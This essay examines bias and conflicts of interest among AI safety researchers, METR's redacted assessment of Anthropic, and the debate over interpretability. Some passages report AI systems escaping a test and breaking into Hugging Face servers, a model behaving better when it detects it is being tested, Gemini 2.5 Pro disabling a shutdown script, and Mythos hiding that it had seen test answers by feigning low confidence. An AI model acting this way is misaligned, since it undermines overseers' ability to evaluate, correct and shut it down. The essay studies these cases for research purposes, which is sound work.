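The clearest experiments on self-serving judgment asked students to settle a lawsuit. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the same papers from a case about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One student played the motorcyclist, who wanted $100,000, and the other played the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The two then tried to settle, and both lost money if they delayed.

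Among students who learned their side before reading the case papers, those on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $18,500 higher than those on the driver's side, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among students who learned their side after reading, the difference was only about $7,000, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Both groups had the same financial interest during the bargaining, so much of the bias seems to have come from reading the evidence with a side in mind, before anyone had to defend a conclusion.

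This is somewhat reassuring about Carlsmith, who pointed out that he had published many of his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic. It is less reassuring about someone who first studies alignment as an employee of an AI company.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes attempts to reduce the bias. Telling students about it didn't make them less biased. Having them write the most convincing essay they could for the other side didn't help either, and if anything moved the two sides' guesses further apart. But when students learned about the bias and then listed the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. These groups were small, and the students spent only an afternoon on the lawsuit, so the results may not apply to people whose careers are at stake.

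Still, the contrast is useful to anyone who asks researchers for reasons. Listing the weakest points in their own argument seems more likely to improve researchers' judgment than summarizing a critic's argument well, which may do little. Carlsmith's footnotes come close to such a list.

Auditors face a problem more like that of safety researchers, because they check the accounts of companies that pay them. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the way auditors lose their independence "moral seduction". An auditor accepts one debatable figure, then a slightly worse one that resembles it, usually without deciding to help the client cheat. Each decision seems reasonable when she compares it with the last.

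*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which students estimated the value of a fictional company. All of them had the same information, but some acted as auditors for the seller and others for the buyer. They later gave private estimates and could earn money by matching the view of impartial experts, but the seller's auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher than the buyer's auditors did. The students seem to have believed their figures, so if asked for their reasons, they would probably have given honest but biased ones. In a similar test, 139 professional auditors were more willing to accept a company's accounts when they imagined that it had hired them.

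Two studies suggest that intelligence doesn't protect people from overlooking their biases, though neither studied people with millions of dollars at stake. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, asked students how prone they and others were to several errors of reasoning. Students generally thought other people were more prone to them. Those with higher cognitive ability were, if anything, slightly more likely to think so, and people who saw their own biases more clearly were no better at avoiding the errors. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, used a different measure and found little connection between intelligence and the tendency to see others as more biased than oneself.

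### When people disclose a conflict

Readers might be able to correct for a bias if they knew about it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated how much money was in jars of coins seen only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participants' estimates were accurate, while others earned more when the estimates were high.

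| How the experimenters paid the adviser | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| For high estimates, without telling the estimator | about $20 | about $17 |
| For high estimates, and the estimator knew | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest made the advisers' advice worse. They may have felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning, or they may have done so because they expected people to discount what they said. Estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than when they didn't know about the conflict.

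Other experiments haven't always found this harm. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) found that disclosure made no significant difference to how truthful advisers were or how much people trusted them. Disclosure can backfire, but we shouldn't assume that it usually will.

The jar experiment also leaves out the most useful part of Carlsmith's post, which is that readers could question each argument. Estimators knew how the adviser got paid, but couldn't ask for reasons or look at the coins themselves. Carlsmith's readers were in a similar position only when he asked them to trust a judgment he hadn't explained.

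Drug trials are a better comparison, because researchers publish their methods in detail and usually name their funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely than others to report favorable results and 34% more likely to draw favorable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independently funded trials reported favorable results, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded trials would.

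The industry trials did no worse on the usual quality checks, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who checked a single trial step by step could easily find nothing wrong. The bias may come from earlier choices, such as the comparison drug and its dose, or from not publishing trials with unwelcome results.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) found bias by comparing company-funded trials that tested one antipsychotic drug against another. In 90% of them, the overall result favored the sponsor's drug. The drugs can't all be better than one another, so something had gone wrong, even if no single paper showed what it was.

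Someone could study AI companies the same way. If researchers at every company conclude that their own employer has the safest approach, at least some of them must be wrong. Readers would then know how much to trust the group as a whole, though not which arguments are faulty.

### What insiders may say

The discussion so far has assumed that insiders can publish their reasons. Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval for public writing about his work there, but may write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he isn't speaking for the company. He said that being unable to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He also expected informal pressure and lack of time to interfere with his writing.

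In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

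The researchers rejected this account in an open letter. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, but that nobody had given him more details. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in after its AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

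A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information, but it can also use confidentiality to punish inconvenient people. Its public statement would be much the same in either case, so outsiders can't tell which it is doing without seeing the messages and the policies.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the letter warned that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. This is the dismissed researchers' impression, and they have an interest in being believed. But if employees don't know which conversation could get them fired, the cautious ones will say less, and readers will see only the arguments that felt safe to publish.

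### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

A company can also let outsiders examine what it won't publish. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic trying to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

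METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic could remove anything from the report that wasn't already public, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

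Readers can still check part of the case. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, METR estimated growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Someone who saw only these figures might reasonably settle on a number below two. To accept METR's conclusion, they have to trust its reading of evidence they can't see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR has a stronger case than it could show in the public report.

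It is unclear whether Anthropic had more to gain from a low estimate or a high one. A low estimate would help the company seem safe, since rapid acceleration is one of the main things people fear, but a high one might impress investors.

The assessment exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording wasn't false, but people who read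 only that version could not have known what it left out.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had apparently already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

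METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable before METR had reached any conclusion.

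In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would normally have a conflict of interest in auditing it, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

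These are serious weaknesses, but METR has criticized AI companies despite having friends there. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a survey about how staff used the company's models. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, and questions that were too vague, to provide much evidence about the risk.

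### What each remedy can fix

Disclosing a conflict of interest takes little effort, and Carlsmith's disclosure gave his readers something definite to ask about. But they couldn't tell from it how much to correct for the conflict. Disclosure is more useful when an author also says which judgments the conflict might affect and lists the weakest points in the argument.

Giving up shares removes one financial interest completely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that outside evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. It doesn't apply this standard to Anthropic's own safety staff, although they make many of the judgments that evaluators later review. Carlsmith considered several alternatives, including paying everyone in cash and paying only safety staff in cash at the same total value. If a company instead expected safety staff to refuse their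 shares, they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more capable, and some good researchers might choose capabilities work instead. Paying safety staff the full amount in cash avoids that problem, but they would still have a salary to lose and friends who own shares.

Researchers could also commit themselves before they know what they stand to lose from a decision. One critic of Anthropic has urged its staff to write down what evidence would make them leave. A useful commitment has to be specific. "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" allows almost any excuse for staying. A researcher could instead write that she will publicly oppose a release if a model disables its monitoring in tests and the company hasn't fixed the cause within three months. She should write this before she owns shares in the company, and give a copy to someone who doesn't work there.

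Medicine offers some evidence for this approach. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed, including the quality of ordinary treatment, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

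A general promise to be honest probably does much less. A 2012 paper reported that people filled in forms more truthfully if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Ariella Kristal and colleagues (2020), who included the original authors, found no such effect in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, which included a direct replication with 1,235 participants. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found signs of fabricated data.

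Carlsmith noted that Anthropic had revised its safety policy in ways that critics thought weakened it. He hadn't studied the changes closely and thought they might have been reasonable, but he took them as a sign that voluntary policies can guarantee little when competition increases.

Outside review can catch things that authors miss or leave out, as METR's work shows, but how much it catches depends on who controls the final text. For a September 2026 summary of its tests on another Anthropic model, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the result. In the later assessment, Anthropic could only remove information, and METR could report any removals and whether the conclusions depended on the missing information. The later arrangement is better because readers at least know where they are relying on trust.

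Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants evaluators to go further and publish their methods and as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. Public evidence would let other scientists, who have much less to gain from faster AI than the companies' employees do, tell a careful evaluator from one who is friendly to the company.

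Anthropic says some of the withheld information is commercially sensitive or could help people misuse AI. Outsiders can't judge how often that is true without seeing the information, but a body with legal authority could demand it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the unredacted report, which would let people Anthropic didn't choose decide whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusion.

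## Interpretability research as a test case

Outsiders may never see the evidence METR saw about Anthropic. The long argument over interpretability is much easier to follow, because researchers have mostly conducted it in public and published the relevant experiments. Interpretability is the attempt to find out how a neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well at its task, and nobody knows what calculations the trained network performs. But researchers can record the activity inside a network while it runs, change part of it, and see how that affects the output. The most ambitious version, mechanistic interpretability, aims to specify the whole computation, perhaps as explicitly as a computer program, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024).

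### Conviction first, reasons later

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that networks contain "features", internal signals for things a person could name, such as a curve or a dog's head, and that these features connect in circuits people can understand. They called these claims speculative and supported them with examples from a network that recognizes images. The examples were good, but the researchers had picked them, so nobody knew whether the rest of the network was as orderly, and the early program relied largely on the conviction that it would be.

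In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (March 2022), Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability research would make AI safer. For example, researchers might check a finished model for deception, find out why it gave a bad answer, or give regulators something to inspect. One entry was the argument that the field may not need a theory of impact, because understanding a mysterious system would almost certainly help. A small discussion group rated the entries and ranked help for other alignment research first, checking for deception second, and this argument fifteenth.

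Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours. He was already an interpretability researcher, so its arguments can't have brought him to the field. This is the order Kulveit describes, in which people reach a judgment and look for the arguments afterward. The arguments were still useful because writing them down let other people object to them.

In the comments on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Rohin Shah objected to auditing. He argued that a model found safe by an audit would have been safe anyway, and that if an audit finds a model deadly, its developer holds it back but a less careful company releases another one. A year later Shah thought he had understated the value of audits, since companies might race less if they knew their rivals were checking carefully. A LessWrong curator had long felt that interpretability should help somehow, but had "a surprisingly hard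 time" spelling out how.

### The attack on the list

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie taught interpretability in AI safety courses and had come to think he was steering too many students into it. In August 2023 he answered Nanda's list almost point by point in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that whatever someone hoped to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. If a company ever caught a model deceiving people, he expected the company to have used ordinary prompts rather than studied the model's internals.

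He also thought researchers could not make a model safe by listing all its features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might mean that a system is dangerous, or only that it can recognize a gun. He doubted that Anthropic's new method for extracting cleaner features would make this plan work. He also thought the field attracted too many beginners. At one training program that June, 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability.

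Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, since nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

Shah, who worked at Google DeepMind, didn't try to trace each project to its eventual impact either. But he wanted researchers to use interpretability on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model. He wrote that such a task "keeps you honest", because someone who has misunderstood the model will fail at it.

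Segerie doesn't seem to have persuaded many people who already favored interpretability. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. One reader who was considering doing more interpretability work read the critique to see if it would change their mind, and reported that it mostly hadn't. Within a few months, an experiment made the field more popular than ever.

### Splitting activity into readable features

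Networks seem to store concepts as combinations of neurons, not with one neuron for each concept as researchers had hoped. Four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept uses a different pair. Each neuron then responds to three unrelated concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this mixing. It is trained to rewrite the first network's activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original activity from that list. In the example, the list would have six entries, and ideally only one would be active when one concept was present. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they look at the text that activates each entry to work out what it seems to mean.

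Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) reports that in 2023 this method produced entries people could read, including one for God, in a small model with 512 neurons. Tens of millions of dollars in funding followed.

The result also impressed Segerie, the field's best-known critic. Around the start of 2025, he graded his old claims one by one. He was surprised that autoencoders worked so well, since friends of his had tried the idea without success, and he wrote "I was too confident". He still doubted that autoencoders would make models safe. A few months later, another experiment moved some of the field's leaders toward his view.

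### Google DeepMind's test

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them mostly by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activations and how few active entries they needed. The scores improved, but it was unclear how useful the improvements were. The team therefore tested the autoencoders on a task that people outside interpretability would care about, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025.

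The task was to tell whether a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, and some harmless ones looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capitals. The researchers trained their classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks the classifiers had never seen.

Smith and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier. The first, a linear probe, is one of the simplest tools in the field. It gives each number in the model's activity a weight and adds up the results. The second used only one or a few of the autoencoder's entries. They expected the second to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

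They scored each classifier by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

- **Linear probe:** It scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.
- **One autoencoder entry:** It couldn't separate even the training prompts properly.
- **About 20 entries:** They handled familiar kinds of prompt well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

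Further training of the autoencoder on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder was losing information needed for classification.

The autoencoder also helped the team find a flaw in the data. One of its best entries for separating the two groups responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples included questions. The team fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too and made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder.

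One task can't show that a method is useless. Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but would not have changed direction because of it alone. They were more worried that several other groups had tried autoencoders on practical tasks and few had found a clear advantage. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising, such as spotting flaws in a dataset. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the second isn't a fully independent check.

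It is also good evidence because the researchers had hoped for the opposite result. They recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong alternative.

A later experiment helps explain why the usual scores had been so encouraging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, so a team that measured only the variation could easily have thought it was making progress.

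### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Nanda's team stopped treating autoencoders as a priority. On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had also given up its aim of completely reverse engineering networks. The team would instead start from a problem that matters for safety and choose a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress on that problem. Researchers would try the simplest methods first, even if these didn't involve looking inside a model.

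Nanda's team took its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehavior in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model detected that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity associated with recognizing tests and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The best version of the pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. Subtracting the pattern might have caused misbehavior instead of revealing it, though Nanda's team doubts this.

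In another case, the team asked why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some math problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They didn't need to study its internals, as Segerie would have predicted.

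Nanda's team cites disappointing experiments and newer models that behave in more interesting ways among its main reasons for the change. But an argument had helped the team choose those experiments. Shah recommended practical tasks in 2023 and coauthored the March 2025 results, and in its December announcement the team thanks him for being right about many of the points "well before we were". His argument was about how researchers could tell whether they understood a model, while Segerie's was about whether understanding it would prevent a catastrophe, which no quick experiment could settle.

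### Gao's defense of the ambitious program

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied four days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger often finds several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

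Gao describes a way to test this. Researchers can write down what they think a feature means, replace the network's real activity with the activity their explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time.

Gao cites much simpler explanations as evidence of progress. A well-known 2022 study explained one small behavior with more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

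The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the older study explained an existing model, whereas Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained new models with most of the connections set to zero to make them easier to understand. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, OpenAI calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and expects a long path from these models to the most powerful ones.

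One commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal was possible, arguing that large models absorb so much of reality's detail that no person could hold a complete explanation of one in mind. Another thought the pragmatic methods had limited potential, because developers who train a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide whatever triggered the signal.

By this point, both camps wanted experiments that could show them when they were wrong, but they disagreed about what to measure. Nanda's team would judge even ambitious work by whether it helps with a practical task, while Gao would judge it by whether the explanation is faithful to the network. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique from 2026, argues that always requiring researchers to beat simpler methods selects for work that does so rather than work that produces understanding. That is a fair worry about Google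 DeepMind's approach, but the autoencoder results are a warning for Gao's side too, because researchers had spent a year improving a score that was a poor guide to what they wanted to know.

### Interpretability in 2026

Neither side had persuaded the other by the end of 2025. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability, and OpenAI was still pursuing sparse circuits.

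The most useful new tools don't clearly belong to either program. Researchers can now train one model to describe another's internal activity in plain English. Anthropic used such a tool on its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had come across the answers to a test it was taking. According to Astral Codex Ten, the description indicated that Mythos would give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would "look suspicious". Mythos did so, and a reader who saw only the answer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

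These descriptions can be wrong, though, and they don't explain how the model works. Even a correct description may not show developers what to change. Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder to study cases in which Mythos took reckless actions on a computer, and found features for security risks and unsafe code. When researchers blocked these features, Mythos became more aggressive, apparently because the features had helped it recognize what it shouldn't do.

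In late summer 2026, critics worried that OpenAI's design for GPT-6 had made the model's written reasoning less informative. Some people suggested that interpretability could replace it, but specialists replied that the tools weren't good enough. Astral Codex Ten's verdict in September was that the tools were "enough to help around the edges".

### Whether the critics saw it coming

Segerie's 2023 attack is specific enough to compare with what happened.

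| His claim in 2023 | His own grade around the start of 2025 | What other work has found |
|---|---|---|
| Other methods usually do the job better | Unsure, but still basically right | A simple probe beat autoencoders, but ordinary tests missed misbehavior that Lindsey's team found from the inside |
| Auditing a model for deception this way is out of reach | Unsure, and a little too strong | Anthropic's tools revealed some concealment, but specialists don't think they are enough |
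| Listing features won't show whether a model is dangerous | Probably right | Blocking features for danger made Mythos more aggressive |
| Useful interpretability will be too risky to publish | Wrong | Companies still publish much of it |

The first row is less of a success for Segerie than it looks. The linear probe that beat the autoencoders also reads a model's internal activity, so it is a cruder kind of interpretability, whereas Segerie had mostly recommended prompts and written reasoning. He did foresee that the field's most popular method might not be worth the investment, but because knowing a model's features wouldn't make it safe. Google DeepMind found a more basic problem, that the features didn't capture harmful intent well.

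A longtime critic of interpretability research, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, called the field's disappointing results "entirely foreseeable". Perhaps they were, but most ambitious research disappoints, so predicting which test autoencoders would fail, and by how much, would have been more impressive. Smith and colleagues came closest to doing this, and they reported that their prediction was wrong.

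This history shows that people can abandon a method they hoped would work, and that a practical test can persuade them when a long critique hasn't, but not how often either happens. Nobody knows what the field would have found if half its researchers had left in 2023, as Segerie might have wanted. The accounts of why people changed their minds also come mostly from those people themselves. Interpretability is a favorable case too, because a researcher can often test an idea within days, while someone trying to define an agent can't.

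### Two weeks to explore

Nanda's team still lets researchers follow a hunch without a theory of impact. They choose a setting that seems likely to matter, such as how models reason through hard problems, and explore it for a fixed time, aiming for two weeks. Every few days they ask what they have found, and at the deadline they look for an objective test of it, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find a test, they either extend the time once, with a new deadline, or move on.

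The test doesn't have to be one that researchers planned. In one project, two researchers compared a model trained to reason with its version from before that training. The models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the trained model reconsidered. The earlier version could also reconsider quite well if something prompted it to, so the researchers guessed that training had mainly taught the model when to reconsider. They let the earlier version write the answers, with the trained model only signaling when to reconsider, and this recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

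This rule is less demanding than the explicit-reasoning norm at the start of a project and more demanding after two weeks. A researcher can begin because an idea feels promising, but needs more than a good explanation to continue past that point. The rule suits people whose judgment is better than their arguments, and it limits the time wasted on a bad hunch.

But some research takes much longer than two weeks to produce any results. Ngo, commenting on the team's announcement, doubted that people could identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. A more recent example is a project Lindsey's team supervised on what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a pattern of activity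 that seemed to represent the character. Only then could they ask useful questions, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the project might have produced nothing if the researchers had looked for a test from the beginning.

How much a time limit costs depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a researcher can try 26 two-week ideas in a year, each with a 10% chance of a result worth one point. That comes to 2.6 points a year on average. Now suppose the same researcher could instead try two six-month ideas, each with a small chance of a result worth 50 points:

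- If the chance is 10%, the slow ideas are worth 10 points a year on average, although in about four years out of five the researcher will have nothing to show.
- If the chance is 1%, they are worth only one point.

The slow ideas are the better choice if their chance of success is above 2.6%, but no one can estimate the chance of a breakthrough that precisely.

Google DeepMind accepts that researchers who follow its rule may miss some important discoveries, and thinks part of the field should work without it. The team expects most researchers to err by doing too much curiosity-driven work, because many of them enjoy it most. It also thinks Lindsey's group can safely ignore the limit, since the group has excellent taste and early access to new models, which usually have something interesting to find. The announcement is a little inconsistent about how strict the limit is. It recommends at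 most one extension, but later describes the deadline as a check-in after which people may continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress.

The softer version is easier to defend. Someone can try one approach for two weeks and then another while staying on the same slow problem. Gao's program will take years if it works at all, but each simpler circuit is a result others can check along the way. The rule is least suited to work like MIRI's search for new foundations, where researchers may go years without an intermediate result and can't tell from that whether to stop.
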